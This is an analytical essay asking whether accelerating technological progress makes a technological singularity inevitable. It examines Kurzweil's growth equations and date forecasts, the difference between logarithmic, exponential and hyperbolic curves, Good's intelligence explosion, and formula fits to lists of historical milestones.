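# Does accelerating technological progress make a technological singularity inevitable?

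## What does the argument claim?

A technological singularity is a proposed point at which technological change, driven by smarter-than-human intelligence, moves beyond human understanding or control. The mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularized the term in a 1993 essay. The futurist Ray Kurzweil linked it to charts that show progress accelerating from the first living cells to the microchip. For most of the idea's history, it was mainly futurists and novelists who discussed it, but in 2026 business leaders took it up. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists some who now say the singularity has begun, including Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and the founders of the payments company Stripe.

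One argument for expecting a singularity starts from the past. Technology has sped up for so long, and so regularly, that supporters of the argument regard the outcome as settled. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. Technological progress has accelerated along a regular curve.
2. The curve will continue.
3. It leads to machines able to design better machines.
4. Their improvement then runs away.
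5. Nothing will prevent this.

Different authors supply different steps of the argument, and the first two come mostly from Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) held that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He wrote that early life needed billions of years for its first steps, while a major change of technical approach now takes only a few years. He expected exponential growth to continue because when one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, reaches its limit, another takes over. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, but computing to keep improving.

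For the third step, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) names four routes to an intellect greater than the human one: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge based his date for the event largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The fourth step goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

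The fifth step has two different defences. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, Kurzweil relies on the trend itself and takes the exponential record as proof that a singularity is inevitable. Vinge relied on competition, arguing that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. But his claim was conditional, since he wrote that the singularity will happen "if" it can. He allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, which would leave the hardware of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s and no runaway to follow.

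It is hard to show that something is inevitable with a five-step argument. If each step had a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be 59%, which is high enough to take seriously but far from certain. Refuting the first or second step would not show that a singularity is unlikely, however, because Good's argument starts at the third step and doesn't depend on a historical trend.

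### Why "logarithmic progress" is a misleading name

People sometimes call the pattern in the first step "logarithmic progress". They usually mean accelerating growth plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Logarithmic growth itself is nearly the opposite. It slows down, because each further equal gain takes a fixed multiple of the time or input that the last one took.

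To see how the curves differ, suppose that a measure of technology equals 1 in year 0 and is growing at that moment by 0.1 a year. All the curves below meet these conditions, with t as the time in years.

| Growth | Formula | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 + ln(1 + 0.1t) | 1.64 | 1.69 | 2.79 |
| Linear | 1 + 0.1t | 1.9 | 2 | 6 |
| S-curve with ceiling 100 | 100/(1 + 99e^(−0.101t)) | 2.45 | 2.70 | 61 |
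| Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 2.46 | 2.72 | 148 |
| Double exponential | e^(2(e^(0.05t) − 1)) | 3.12 | 3.66 | about 5 billion |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 10 | infinite | no meaningful value |

The logarithmic curve takes 17 years to climb from 1 to 2, another 47 to reach 3, and another 127 to reach 4. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage each year, so the exponential curve in the table doubles every 6.9 years for as long as the growth lasts. It becomes enormous but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

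In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, here by about 5% a year. The first doubling takes 6.0 years, the second 4.6 and the third 3.7. Hyperbolic growth, which has the form C/(T − t), accelerates faster. The hyperbolic curve in the table doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and so on. These times add up to exactly 10 years, so the curve doubles an unlimited number of times before year 10. A finite date at which a formula gives an infinite value is a mathematical singularity. The double exponential curve has no singularity because its doubling times shrink so slowly that their sum has no upper limit, which keeps the curve finite at every date.

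An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the examples of epidemics, which must slow down once few people remain to infect, and the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. In the year 9 column, the S-curve is at 2.45 and the exponential is at 2.46. Hardly any real measurement of technology could detect that difference, even though the S-curve levels off at 100 and the exponential has no ceiling. By year 50, the exponential is more than twice as high. A good exponential fit to past data therefore only weakly supports the second step of the argument, at least while the ceiling is still far off.

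### What a logarithmic scale can and cannot change

An exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale because the logarithm of e^(0.1t) is 0.1t. The slope of the line is the growth rate. The logarithm of the hyperbola is −ln(1 − 0.1t), which still becomes infinite at year 10. The hyperbola reaches 10 at year 9, 100 at year 9.9 and 1,000 at year 9.99, so on a logarithmic scale it rises by equal steps in shorter and shorter intervals. Taking the logarithm a second time would not change the date at which it becomes infinite.

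A straight line on a logarithmic chart, however steep, therefore shows growth that never reaches a mathematical singularity. When Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by speed per thousand dollars, the points bent upward even on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and then to one year. He interpreted this as double exponential growth. But hyperbolic growth also bends upward on such a chart, and it reaches infinity at a finite date, which double exponential growth never does. The bend alone can't show which kind of growth this is.

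Kurzweil wrote that growth rates "remain finite", and described the singularity as the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth. But where an exponential curve looks nearly vertical depends on how much of it is drawn. The exponential in the table seems to turn sharply upward at around year 35 if it is drawn on an ordinary scale up to year 50. If it is drawn up to year 100, it seems to turn upward at around year 85, and the curve looks flat at year 35. Singling out a date requires a fixed standard outside the curve, and Kurzweil's is the speed at which people without technological enhancement can follow events.

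The computer scientist Edward Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano disputed this last claim in a comment under the post, writing that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run, with population growth rising from 0.001% a year to 1%. He agreed that growth would not become infinite, since he thought it would eventually meet its limits, but asked whether it might first reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity anyway. This seems the more useful question, since the claim that matters to human affairs does not depend on growth becoming infinite.

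### Which measure of progress?

Another difficulty is that the shape of a curve depends on what its author chose to measure. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a later post in the same Princeton CITP series, Felten notes that anyone can make a steadily rising measure exponential by exponentiating it, or make an exponential measure rise steadily by taking its logarithm.

Felten used chess as his example. The Elo system rates players so that a lead of 100 points means an expected 64% of the points in a match. Chess programs had improved linearly for decades, by about 50 Elo points a year, while the computers they ran on became exponentially faster. Felten defined "ExpElo" as the exponential of the Elo rating. It predicts the same results, but the same programs improve exponentially on it. He preferred Elo as the natural measure, partly because the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of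 player evenly, 200 points apart. A reader, Sami Liedes, objected that games only put players in order, so any number attached to that order is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but thought that other tasks do have a natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition system gets wrong.

Some features of progress remain when the scale changes. No player can do better than perfect play, which Felten, using another researcher's estimate, put at a rating of about 3600 when the best programs were rated 3400 to 3500. Progress towards that limit has to flatten on both scales. A hyperbola also still becomes infinite at the same date, as the logarithms above showed. However, calling progress "linear" or "exponential" means little unless the units are specified.

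This matters most for the move from the second step to the third. We can measure when calculations per second per dollar have doubled, but intelligence has no agreed unit. An accurate chart of computing power therefore doesn't show how fast machines are becoming more intelligent. If ability rises only with the logarithm of computing power, for example, exponential growth in computing produces linear growth in ability.

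### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" was first used in this setting to describe acceleration. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published in 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers, including Kurzweil, quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary, written after von Neumann's death. The summary doesn't mention thinking machines, and in the memoir it directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Vinge noticed this and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Kurzweil's singularity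 is also defined by the pace of change, although he expects machine intelligence to drive that pace.

Good described a runaway process he called an "intelligence explosion," in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. His reasoning doesn't depend on a long record of accelerating technology. Even if technology had advanced slowly for centuries, an explosion could in principle happen once the first machine able to design better ones existed. Good also judged it more probable than not that people would build this machine in the twentieth century, but they didn't.

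Vinge himself used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. He called it a point "where our models must be discarded", and treated superhuman intelligence as its essential feature. Forecasters can extrapolate the behaviour of people, or of tools that people control, but on this view they cannot predict the choices of minds more intelligent than their own.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted these ideas into three schools: accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the event horizon. He observed that their modest forms support one another, but their strong forms conflict. In the modest forms, technological change speeds up further change, smarter minds would improve the technology of making minds, and the resulting world would be stranger than any before it. The conflict appears when someone predicts the world of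 2099 by extending the historical curve of computing past the first smarter-than-human machine. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim that nobody can make such predictions. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim that progress will leave the old curve as soon as minds running at the speed of transistors take over the work from human brains.

Kurzweil had already rejected the first objection, arguing that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. The second is harder to answer and exposes a tension between steps two and four. Runaway improvement would replace the curve with a steeper one, so the five steps are consistent only if the curve is used to predict when the first machine designers will arrive and nothing later. Vinge used it this way, estimating the date of the event from hardware trends and declining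 to forecast what came after.

People who announced the singularity in 2026 used the word in different senses. In July, Altman said that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the word as the threshold at which technology can improve itself, which is close to Good's sense. Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected Altman's claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. By December, Altman was placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity", and Sanders (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) quoted Vinge to an audience at the International Monetary Fund, but described the start of an acceleration in which AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. His evidence included AI contributions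 to long-standing mathematical problems and the remote operation of laboratory equipment. Stripe's founders, who called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", had business data to support them, and Kahn reports that new sign-ups to the company rose by 50% in a year.

Evidence of this sort can show that things are moving faster, but not by itself that they will run away, since a field may speed up a great deal and then settle at a new, steady rate. Not all of these speakers accept the fifth step. In the December interview, Altman said that people would need to limit how fast and how far AI improves itself, which makes sense only if somebody can impose those limits.

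## How does Kurzweil derive a singularity from accelerating progress?

Kurzweil starts from a general claim about evolution, restates it as a few equations, and takes his dates from a curve fitted to computer prices. The equations leave out part of the general claim, and they determine the curve's shape but not its dates.

### Two feedback loops

The law of accelerating returns, as Kurzweil stated it in 2001, contains two feedback loops. In the first, which gives the law its basic form, each advance provides better tools for making the next. DNA, for example, gave evolution a way to record the results of its earlier experiments, and today's computers help engineers design tomorrow's. The second loop adds resources. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, and the growth rate itself then grows exponentially. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005)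 gave the example of the computer industry, which grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, identified the quantity that grows as "order", which he defined as information that fits a purpose. For organisms the purpose is survival, and for a program that evolves investment strategies it is making money. More data does not mean more order, and a simple theory can have more order than a complicated one. But he gave no unit for order, so nobody can check directly whether it rises exponentially.

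Kurzweil used two proxies for technological progress. One is the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes in technical approach, which he said doubles every decade. The other is the power of information technology, which he said doubles about every year. He based his best-known claim about the 21st century on paradigm shifts and his predicted dates on computing power.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

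Kurzweil claims that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to get this figure by assuming that the rate doubles every decade and counting each decade at its closing rate. If the rate was 1 in 2000, it is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. The 2000s then contribute 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the 2010s contribute 40, and the 2090s contribute 10,240. The ten decades total 20,460 years.

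This method overstates the total, because the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. If the rate rises continuously, the sum is (10/ln 2)(2^10 − 1), or about 14,760 years. Counting at closing rates also accounts for some of Kurzweil's other figures. He wrote that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. Closing rates give 20 years of progress from 2000 to 2010, 40 from 2010 to 2020 and 40 from 2020 to 2025, for a total of 100. With continuous growth, the same progress takes about 30 calendar years. For the whole 20th century, closing rates give 20 years of progress, which is the figure Kurzweil used from 2004, although he had used 25 in 2001.

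An error of about a third matters little to a claim this large. Half of the 20,460 years fall in the 2090s, so the total depends mainly on whether a doubling time inferred from lists of historical milestones still holds ninety years later.

Kurzweil wrote in his 2005 book that the next twenty years' worth of progress after 2000 would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, reads this literally, adds "and so on", and finds that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil gave only two intervals, and they roughly match what happens if the rate of progress doubles every decade. Successive portions of twenty years then take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total grows without limit. Bess's more general objection,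 that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice, does not depend on this passage.

### The equations

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, puts both loops into mathematical form. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, t is time, and c1 to c4 are constants. The loop of better tools takes two equations:

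V = c1 W

dW/dt = c2 V

Kurzweil assumes that computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, so V = c1 W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = c2 V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2 W. The solution is W = W0 e^(c1c2 t), where W0 is knowledge at time zero, so knowledge grows exponentially at the constant rate c1c2.

For the loop of growing resources, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and lets it grow exponentially. Knowledge now grows in proportion to the amount of computing as well as its power:

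N = c3 e^(c4 t)

dW/dt = c2 N V = c1c2c3 e^(c4 t) W

Dividing by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, c1c2c3 e^(c4 t), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is W = W0 exp((c1c2c3/c4) e^(c4 t)), a double exponential. With c1c2c3 = 0.1, c4 = 0.05 and a starting value of 1, this is the curve in the earlier table that reaches about 5 billion in year 50.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay contained an equivalent equation but solved it incorrectly. His solution has an exponent proportional to t², which would make the growth rate rise by the same amount each year instead of exponentially. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) reproduced that solution and, like Kurzweil, called it double exponential. The appendix gives the correct solution.

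A larger problem is that the model assumes the second level of growth without explaining it. In the solution, the growth rate of knowledge rises at exactly c4, the rate at which spending rises, and the model makes spending depend only on time. Yet according to the law, people spend more because the technology has become more cost-effective, so N should depend on V. Sandberg asked why the resources should not grow with knowledge, for instance through a richer economy, and pointed out that any such feedback produces a singularity at a finite date.

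If spending is proportional to knowledge, the equation becomes dW/dt = kW². If growth starts at 10% a year, the solution is the hyperbola in the earlier table, which becomes infinite in year 10. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out a similar case in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, where the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. His solution, W = tan(t), becomes infinite at t = π/2. Kurzweil's verbal description of the loop of growing resources therefore implies the kind of mathematical singularity he says he does not predict.

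### Formulas that reach infinity

Kurzweil knew that small changes to his equations make them explode. He called V = c1 W a conservative assumption, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. A better circuit, a better processor design and a better algorithm each raise computing power by their own factor. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* follows this thought to its conclusion. If each unit of knowledge multiplies the rate of discovery by a constant C greater than 1, then

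dW/dt = C^W

Starting from W = 0, the solution is W = (1/ln C) × ln(1/(1 − t ln C)), which becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. Kurzweil describes this as "slow logarithmic growth" before an explosion. The formula contains a logarithm, but logarithmic growth slows down over time, and this curve steepens from the start. Its early growth is slow only compared with its growth near the end. With C = 2, W reaches 1 halfway to the singularity, 2 at three-quarters of the way, and only 10 when less than a thousandth of the time remains.

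He also considers a power law, dW/dt = W^a. For any a above 1, W is proportional to 1/(T − t)^(1/(a − 1)) and becomes infinite at date T. If knowledge starts out growing by 10% a year, T is 10/(a − 1) years away, which is 10 years for a = 2, 100 years for a = 1.1 and 1,000 years for a = 1.01. An exponent barely above 1 would be very hard to distinguish from exactly 1 in any historical record.

Kurzweil rejected all these variants because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he thought the trends so far matched a double exponential. His singularity is therefore not a mathematical one. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he again called the term "singularity" a metaphor that does not imply infinite rates of change.

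Kurzweil's appeal to finite resources is weaker than it seems, because they would also stop a double exponential, only somewhat later. Sandberg adds that an equation can describe growth well for a time even if it later goes to infinity. Similarly, physicists use theories of gravity that contain singularities, and take the singularities as signs of where the theories stop applying. Kurzweil's appeal to the data is stronger, but it requires data precise enough to distinguish between two curves that both bend upward on a logarithmic scale.

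In place of a power law he proposed a network effect. If the Internet doubles in size, he argued, its value to each user increases but does not double. Suppose that the value to each of n users grows with log n. The whole network is then worth n log n, which is less than the n² that Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed. Applied to knowledge, this gives equation 14 of the appendix:

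dW/dt = W + W ln W

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the solution as W = exp(e^t), but that function solves a different equation, dW/dt = W ln W. Substituting u = ln W into the printed equation gives du/dt = 1 + u, so u = Ce^t − 1 and W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where C depends on the starting value. The error is harmless because both functions are double exponentials.

The choice of n log n matters much more. Metcalfe's n² would give dW/dt = W², which makes W infinite at a finite date. Sandberg shows that squaring the logarithm is enough to do this too, since dW/dt = W(1 + (ln W)²) has the solution exp(tan t). In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said he found it difficult to justify a power above 1 on theoretical grounds. That is fair, but his equation lies right on the boundary between finite and infinite growth, and only a rough argument about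 the value of the Internet keeps it on the finite side.

### The assumption that carries the result

All of these equations assume that knowledge yields new knowledge without diminishing returns. In dW/dt = c1c2 W, a world with a thousand times as much knowledge discovers a thousand times as much each year. If discoveries become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, the rate of discovery rises less than proportionally with knowledge. W then has an exponent below 1, and its percentage growth rate falls over time.

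If the exponent were 1/2, four times the knowledge would only double the rate of discovery. With constant resources and a starting growth rate of 10% a year, knowledge would reach 12 times its original level by year 50, compared with 148 times under Kurzweil's assumption. If resources grew by 5% a year, it would reach 148 times its original level instead of about 5 billion times. Growing resources would then produce an ordinary exponential rather than a double exponential. Kurzweil assumes in his equations that returns to research do not diminish, but whether they do is an empirical question.

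The record of computing does not settle the question either, because exponential growth can occur without feedback. Sandberg describes a model of Moravec's in which a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, with no help from computers, and computing power rises exponentially with knowledge. Computing power then grows exponentially over time, which is enough to reproduce Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. So if innovations multiply computing power, as Kurzweil says they do, a straight line on a logarithmic chart is no evidence that better computers speed up research.

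### From the curve to the dates

For his dates, Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the calculators and computers of the 20th century. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, which means roughly one calculation a day. By 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4. The formula also implies a doubling time for each year:

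| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

To turn these numbers into forecasts, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10^16 for one brain and 10^26 for the human race, which he counted as 10 billion brains. On these figures, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one brain in about 2023 and of all human brains in about 2049. One cent would buy the capacity of one brain in about 2037.

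He argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move these dates by only a few years, and under his formula this is right. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also gives 10^19 as the capacity needed to simulate every neuron and connection in detail, and that thousandfold increase moves the date only from 2023 to about 2031. But the dates are this stable only if computing keeps growing at an ever faster rate. They also depend on Kurzweil's assumption that machines would mostly do the kind of calculation that neural networks need. He took this to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional computing, and estimated that it brought the dates forward by about six years.

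Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, but nothing in the formula distinguishes that year. At the prices it gives for 2050, a trillion dollars would buy about 4 billion times the capacity of all human brains, which agrees with his forecast that machine intelligence will be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence by mid-century. The choice of 2045 involves judgement because the formula does not determine how large this ratio must be before people can no longer keep up.

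Kurzweil also expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges cannot tell it from a person in a text conversation. He has given this date since 1999, and in 2024 he reaffirmed both 2029 and 2045. He could point to other forecasts that had moved closer to his. A 2018 survey of AI experts had put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026.

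However, Kurzweil's estimate of the growth behind these dates had changed. In the 2024 book, he put the doubling time of computing per dollar at about sixteen months and described its long-term growth as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth and slower than the formula implies. At that rate, computing per dollar doubles 30 times between 2005 and 2045, compared with 40 times at the yearly pace he reported in 2005. The slower pace would leave it about a thousand times lower in 2045, and closing that gap would take more than thirteen additional years, but Kurzweil kept the same date.

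### Where the software comes from

Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence and expected the software to come mainly from copying the design of the brain. He predicted that researchers would first slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every neuron and connection, then use better scanners on living people, and by 2030 send robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. He believed the law of accelerating returns would make scanning precise enough for this, just as it had made sequencing fast enough to read the human genome.

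AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the 2005 book's version of this argument, in which brain-scanning resolution doubles every year, databases of scans and models double about as fast, and working models follow closely behind the data. Understanding of the brain therefore grows exponentially and is sufficient by the time the hardware is ready. By Kurzweil's count, researchers in 2005 had impressive models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected a detailed understanding of the rest within two decades, and effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

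The argument is weakest where it moves from data to understanding. Doubling a scan's resolution does not double our understanding of the brain, and understanding, like intelligence, has no agreed unit.

The software that did arrive came from a different method, which Kurzweil had also mentioned. In 2001 he wrote about training systems built from massively parallel neural networks, and about having computers read all of the world's literature once they could understand it, which he expected in the 2010s. By 2024 his account centered on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and on language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. He describes deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, but nobody built these models by scanning one. The change of method probably helps his forecasts, because training depends on computing power far more directly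 than brain scanning does. A forecast based on hardware may therefore have been better than his original argument for it.

Kurzweil expects a machine that reaches human level to "necessarily soar past" it. Electronic circuits are about ten million times faster than neurons, and machines can copy skills. His company spent years teaching one computer to recognize continuous speech, and any other computer could then download the result in seconds. A machine with human engineering skills could also redesign itself, and each redesign would speed up the next.

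This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that Good's machine designers start runaway growth in intelligence, while Kurzweil's keep an old trend going when unaided people would become too slow to sustain it. He thus avoids the conflict that Yudkowsky saw between extending the curve and expecting machines to break away from it. In Kurzweil's equations, too, the arrival of a human-level machine makes no difference to the curve, because knowledge grows with computing power and spending alone, and there is no term for human researchers. The model therefore cannot show whether or when machines will take over research.

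Kurzweil also relies on speed to describe life after that point. If scientists became a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster, he wrote, an hour would produce a century of progress. A million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century. The estimate is cautious in that it includes no gain from the extra intelligence, but it also assumes that these scientists would never have to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to be built.

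## Do lists of historical milestones show progress speeding up?

The argument starts from the claim that technological progress has accelerated along a regular curve. Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a set of charts called "Countdown to Singularity", which run from the origin of life to the late 20th century. Other researchers have fitted formulas to the same or similar events, and disagree about whether they point to runaway progress or a slowdown. Critics doubt that the pattern reflects anything except the date when each list was compiled.

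### How the charts work

Each point on a chart of milestones marks an event that the list's compiler counts as a major break. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. In Kurzweil's own selection, the first point is the origin of life, two billion years before the first complex cells, and the last is the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line, which he reads as "continual acceleration".

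When the line on this kind of chart is straight and falls at 45 degrees, as this one roughly does, the gap between each milestone and the next is a fixed share of the time from the earlier milestone to the present. If that share is one half, a milestone from a million years ago was followed by another 500,000 years later, and one from 1,000 years ago was followed by another 500 years later. The number of milestones per year is one divided by the gap, or 2 divided by the number of years before the present, so it grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at the present.

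If the rate of milestones instead grew exponentially, say by doubling every 100 million years, it would hardly have changed in the past million years, and the recent half of the chart would be flat. Kurzweil wrote that these charts show order and complexity growing exponentially, but the charts contain only dates and don't measure either one.

### A hyperbola ending in 2029

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a formula to one of these charts. Its data come from the physicist Theodore Modis, who merged lists from thirteen sources into "canonical milestones". The version that Kurzweil used has 27 of them, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Korotayev divided one by each gap to get a rate, then searched for the curve and the end date that came closest to those rates. With t as the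 calendar year, he found

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around AD 29. It accounts for 99.9% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.999).

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the gaps shrink from six billion years to 45 years, and over that range a formula scores well if it gets the order of magnitude right. This formula puts 1.07 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while Modis's list has 1.65 million. Even 27 dates scattered at random along a logarithmic time axis would typically score about 0.97. A real acceleration would spread the milestones this evenly along such an axis, but so would a habit of choosing more events from recent times.

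Korotayev repeated the analysis on a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, and got 1.886/(2027 − t) with an almost identical fit. He reads 2029 as a sign of a turning point after which change slows, and does not expect an explosion at either date. World population followed a curve of the same type for centuries, then departed from it in the early 1970s, decades before the curve would have become infinite, and he expects the rate of milestones to do the same.

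### A model based on combinations

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derived the hyperbola from a theory of how new things arise. They start from the "adjacent possible", an idea of the biologist Stuart Kauffman's, in which each novelty combines elements that already exist. Suppose there are M elements, and that a combination of i of them succeeds with a probability proportional to α^i, where α is below 1, so that larger combinations succeed less often. Summing over all possible combinations gives approximately

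dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M

where ν sets the time scale. Each new element multiplies the rate of discovery by 1 + α. This is the equation dW/dt = C^W again, which Kurzweil considered for knowledge and rejected because it reaches infinity. The variant he rejected fits his milestones.

Write ρ for the rate dM/dt and β for ln(1 + α). Differentiating gives dρ/dt = βρ², and the solution is a hyperbola, ρ = 1/(β(T − t)). Integrating once more gives the number of milestones so far:

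M = constant − (1/β) ln(T − t)

The count of milestones therefore depends logarithmically on the time remaining until T. Unlike ordinary logarithmic growth, which slows down, this growth speeds up as T approaches, because each tenfold cut in the remaining time brings the same number of new milestones, about three on Modis's list. The count becomes infinite at T, but so gradually that it would gain only about two dozen milestones between one year and one second before T.

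The derivation shows that a simple mechanism could produce the curve. It is weaker evidence that this mechanism actually produced it, because Bellina and colleagues infer α from the same dates the model is meant to explain. Some milestones also fit the theory badly. Modis's list includes the fall of Rome and an asteroid impact, neither of which is a combination of earlier milestones.

They add that the infinite date appears only when a model treats time as continuous. If the model moves forward in fixed steps of, say, one year, each step adds a finite number of milestones, so the total stays finite at every date. This is correct, but their own forecast moves from one milestone to the next, and the gaps shrink by about a third each time. They run 45 years, 30, 20 and so on, and add up to about 133 years. That version therefore still reaches infinity, in about 2103 instead of 2058 as in the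 continuous version. A better reason to dismiss the infinite date is that a real milestone takes time to happen.

The predicted singularity dates vary with the method and with how the lists are read. For Modis's list, the continuous model gives a corrected date of 2038. Bellina and colleagues got 2058, plus or minus 18 years, but their dates for his list are 20 years too late because they read his figures as counting back from 2020, when he had counted back from 2000. For Panov's list they got 2016, plus or minus 3 years. Korotayev got 2027 from the same list with a different method, and Panov got 2004 with a third.

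### An S-curve through the same points

Modis draws the opposite conclusion from his own milestones in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2022). He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumes that all his milestones are equally important. The complexity each one adds is then proportional to one divided by that time, a quantity Korotayev calls a rate. Modis fits an S-curve to the running total of these values and finds that it had reached 50.1% of its ceiling by the last milestone, the Internet. Additions shrink past the midpoint of an S-curve, so he concludes that each new milestone will soon add less complexity than the one before.

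An exponential fits the same points about as well, except for the most recent one. The choice between a runaway and a slowdown therefore depends on one gap, the 45 years from the cluster of events around nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to the arrival of the Internet. The previous gap was 50 years, and on the exponential this one should have been about 29 years.

Modis's curve, which is exponential in the number of milestones, is a hyperbola in calendar time. He plots complexity against each milestone's position in the list. A constant percentage gain per milestone then means that each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time. His curve implies milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and an unlimited number of others by the end of 2021 or so. Because the curve is a hyperbola, its failure counts against Korotayev's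 curve as a description of the present, but not against Korotayev's expectation of a slowdown.

### What has happened since the lists ended

These formulas make different predictions for the years since the Internet, which Modis dates to 1995.

| Fit to Modis's list | Next milestone after 1995 | Milestones due by December 2026 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, exponential per milestone | 2009 | no limit | about 2021 |
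| Korotayev, hyperbola | 2011 | 4 | 2029 |
| Bellina and colleagues, milestone by milestone, dates corrected | 2025 | 1 | about 2083 |
| Modis, S-curve | 2033 | 0 | never |

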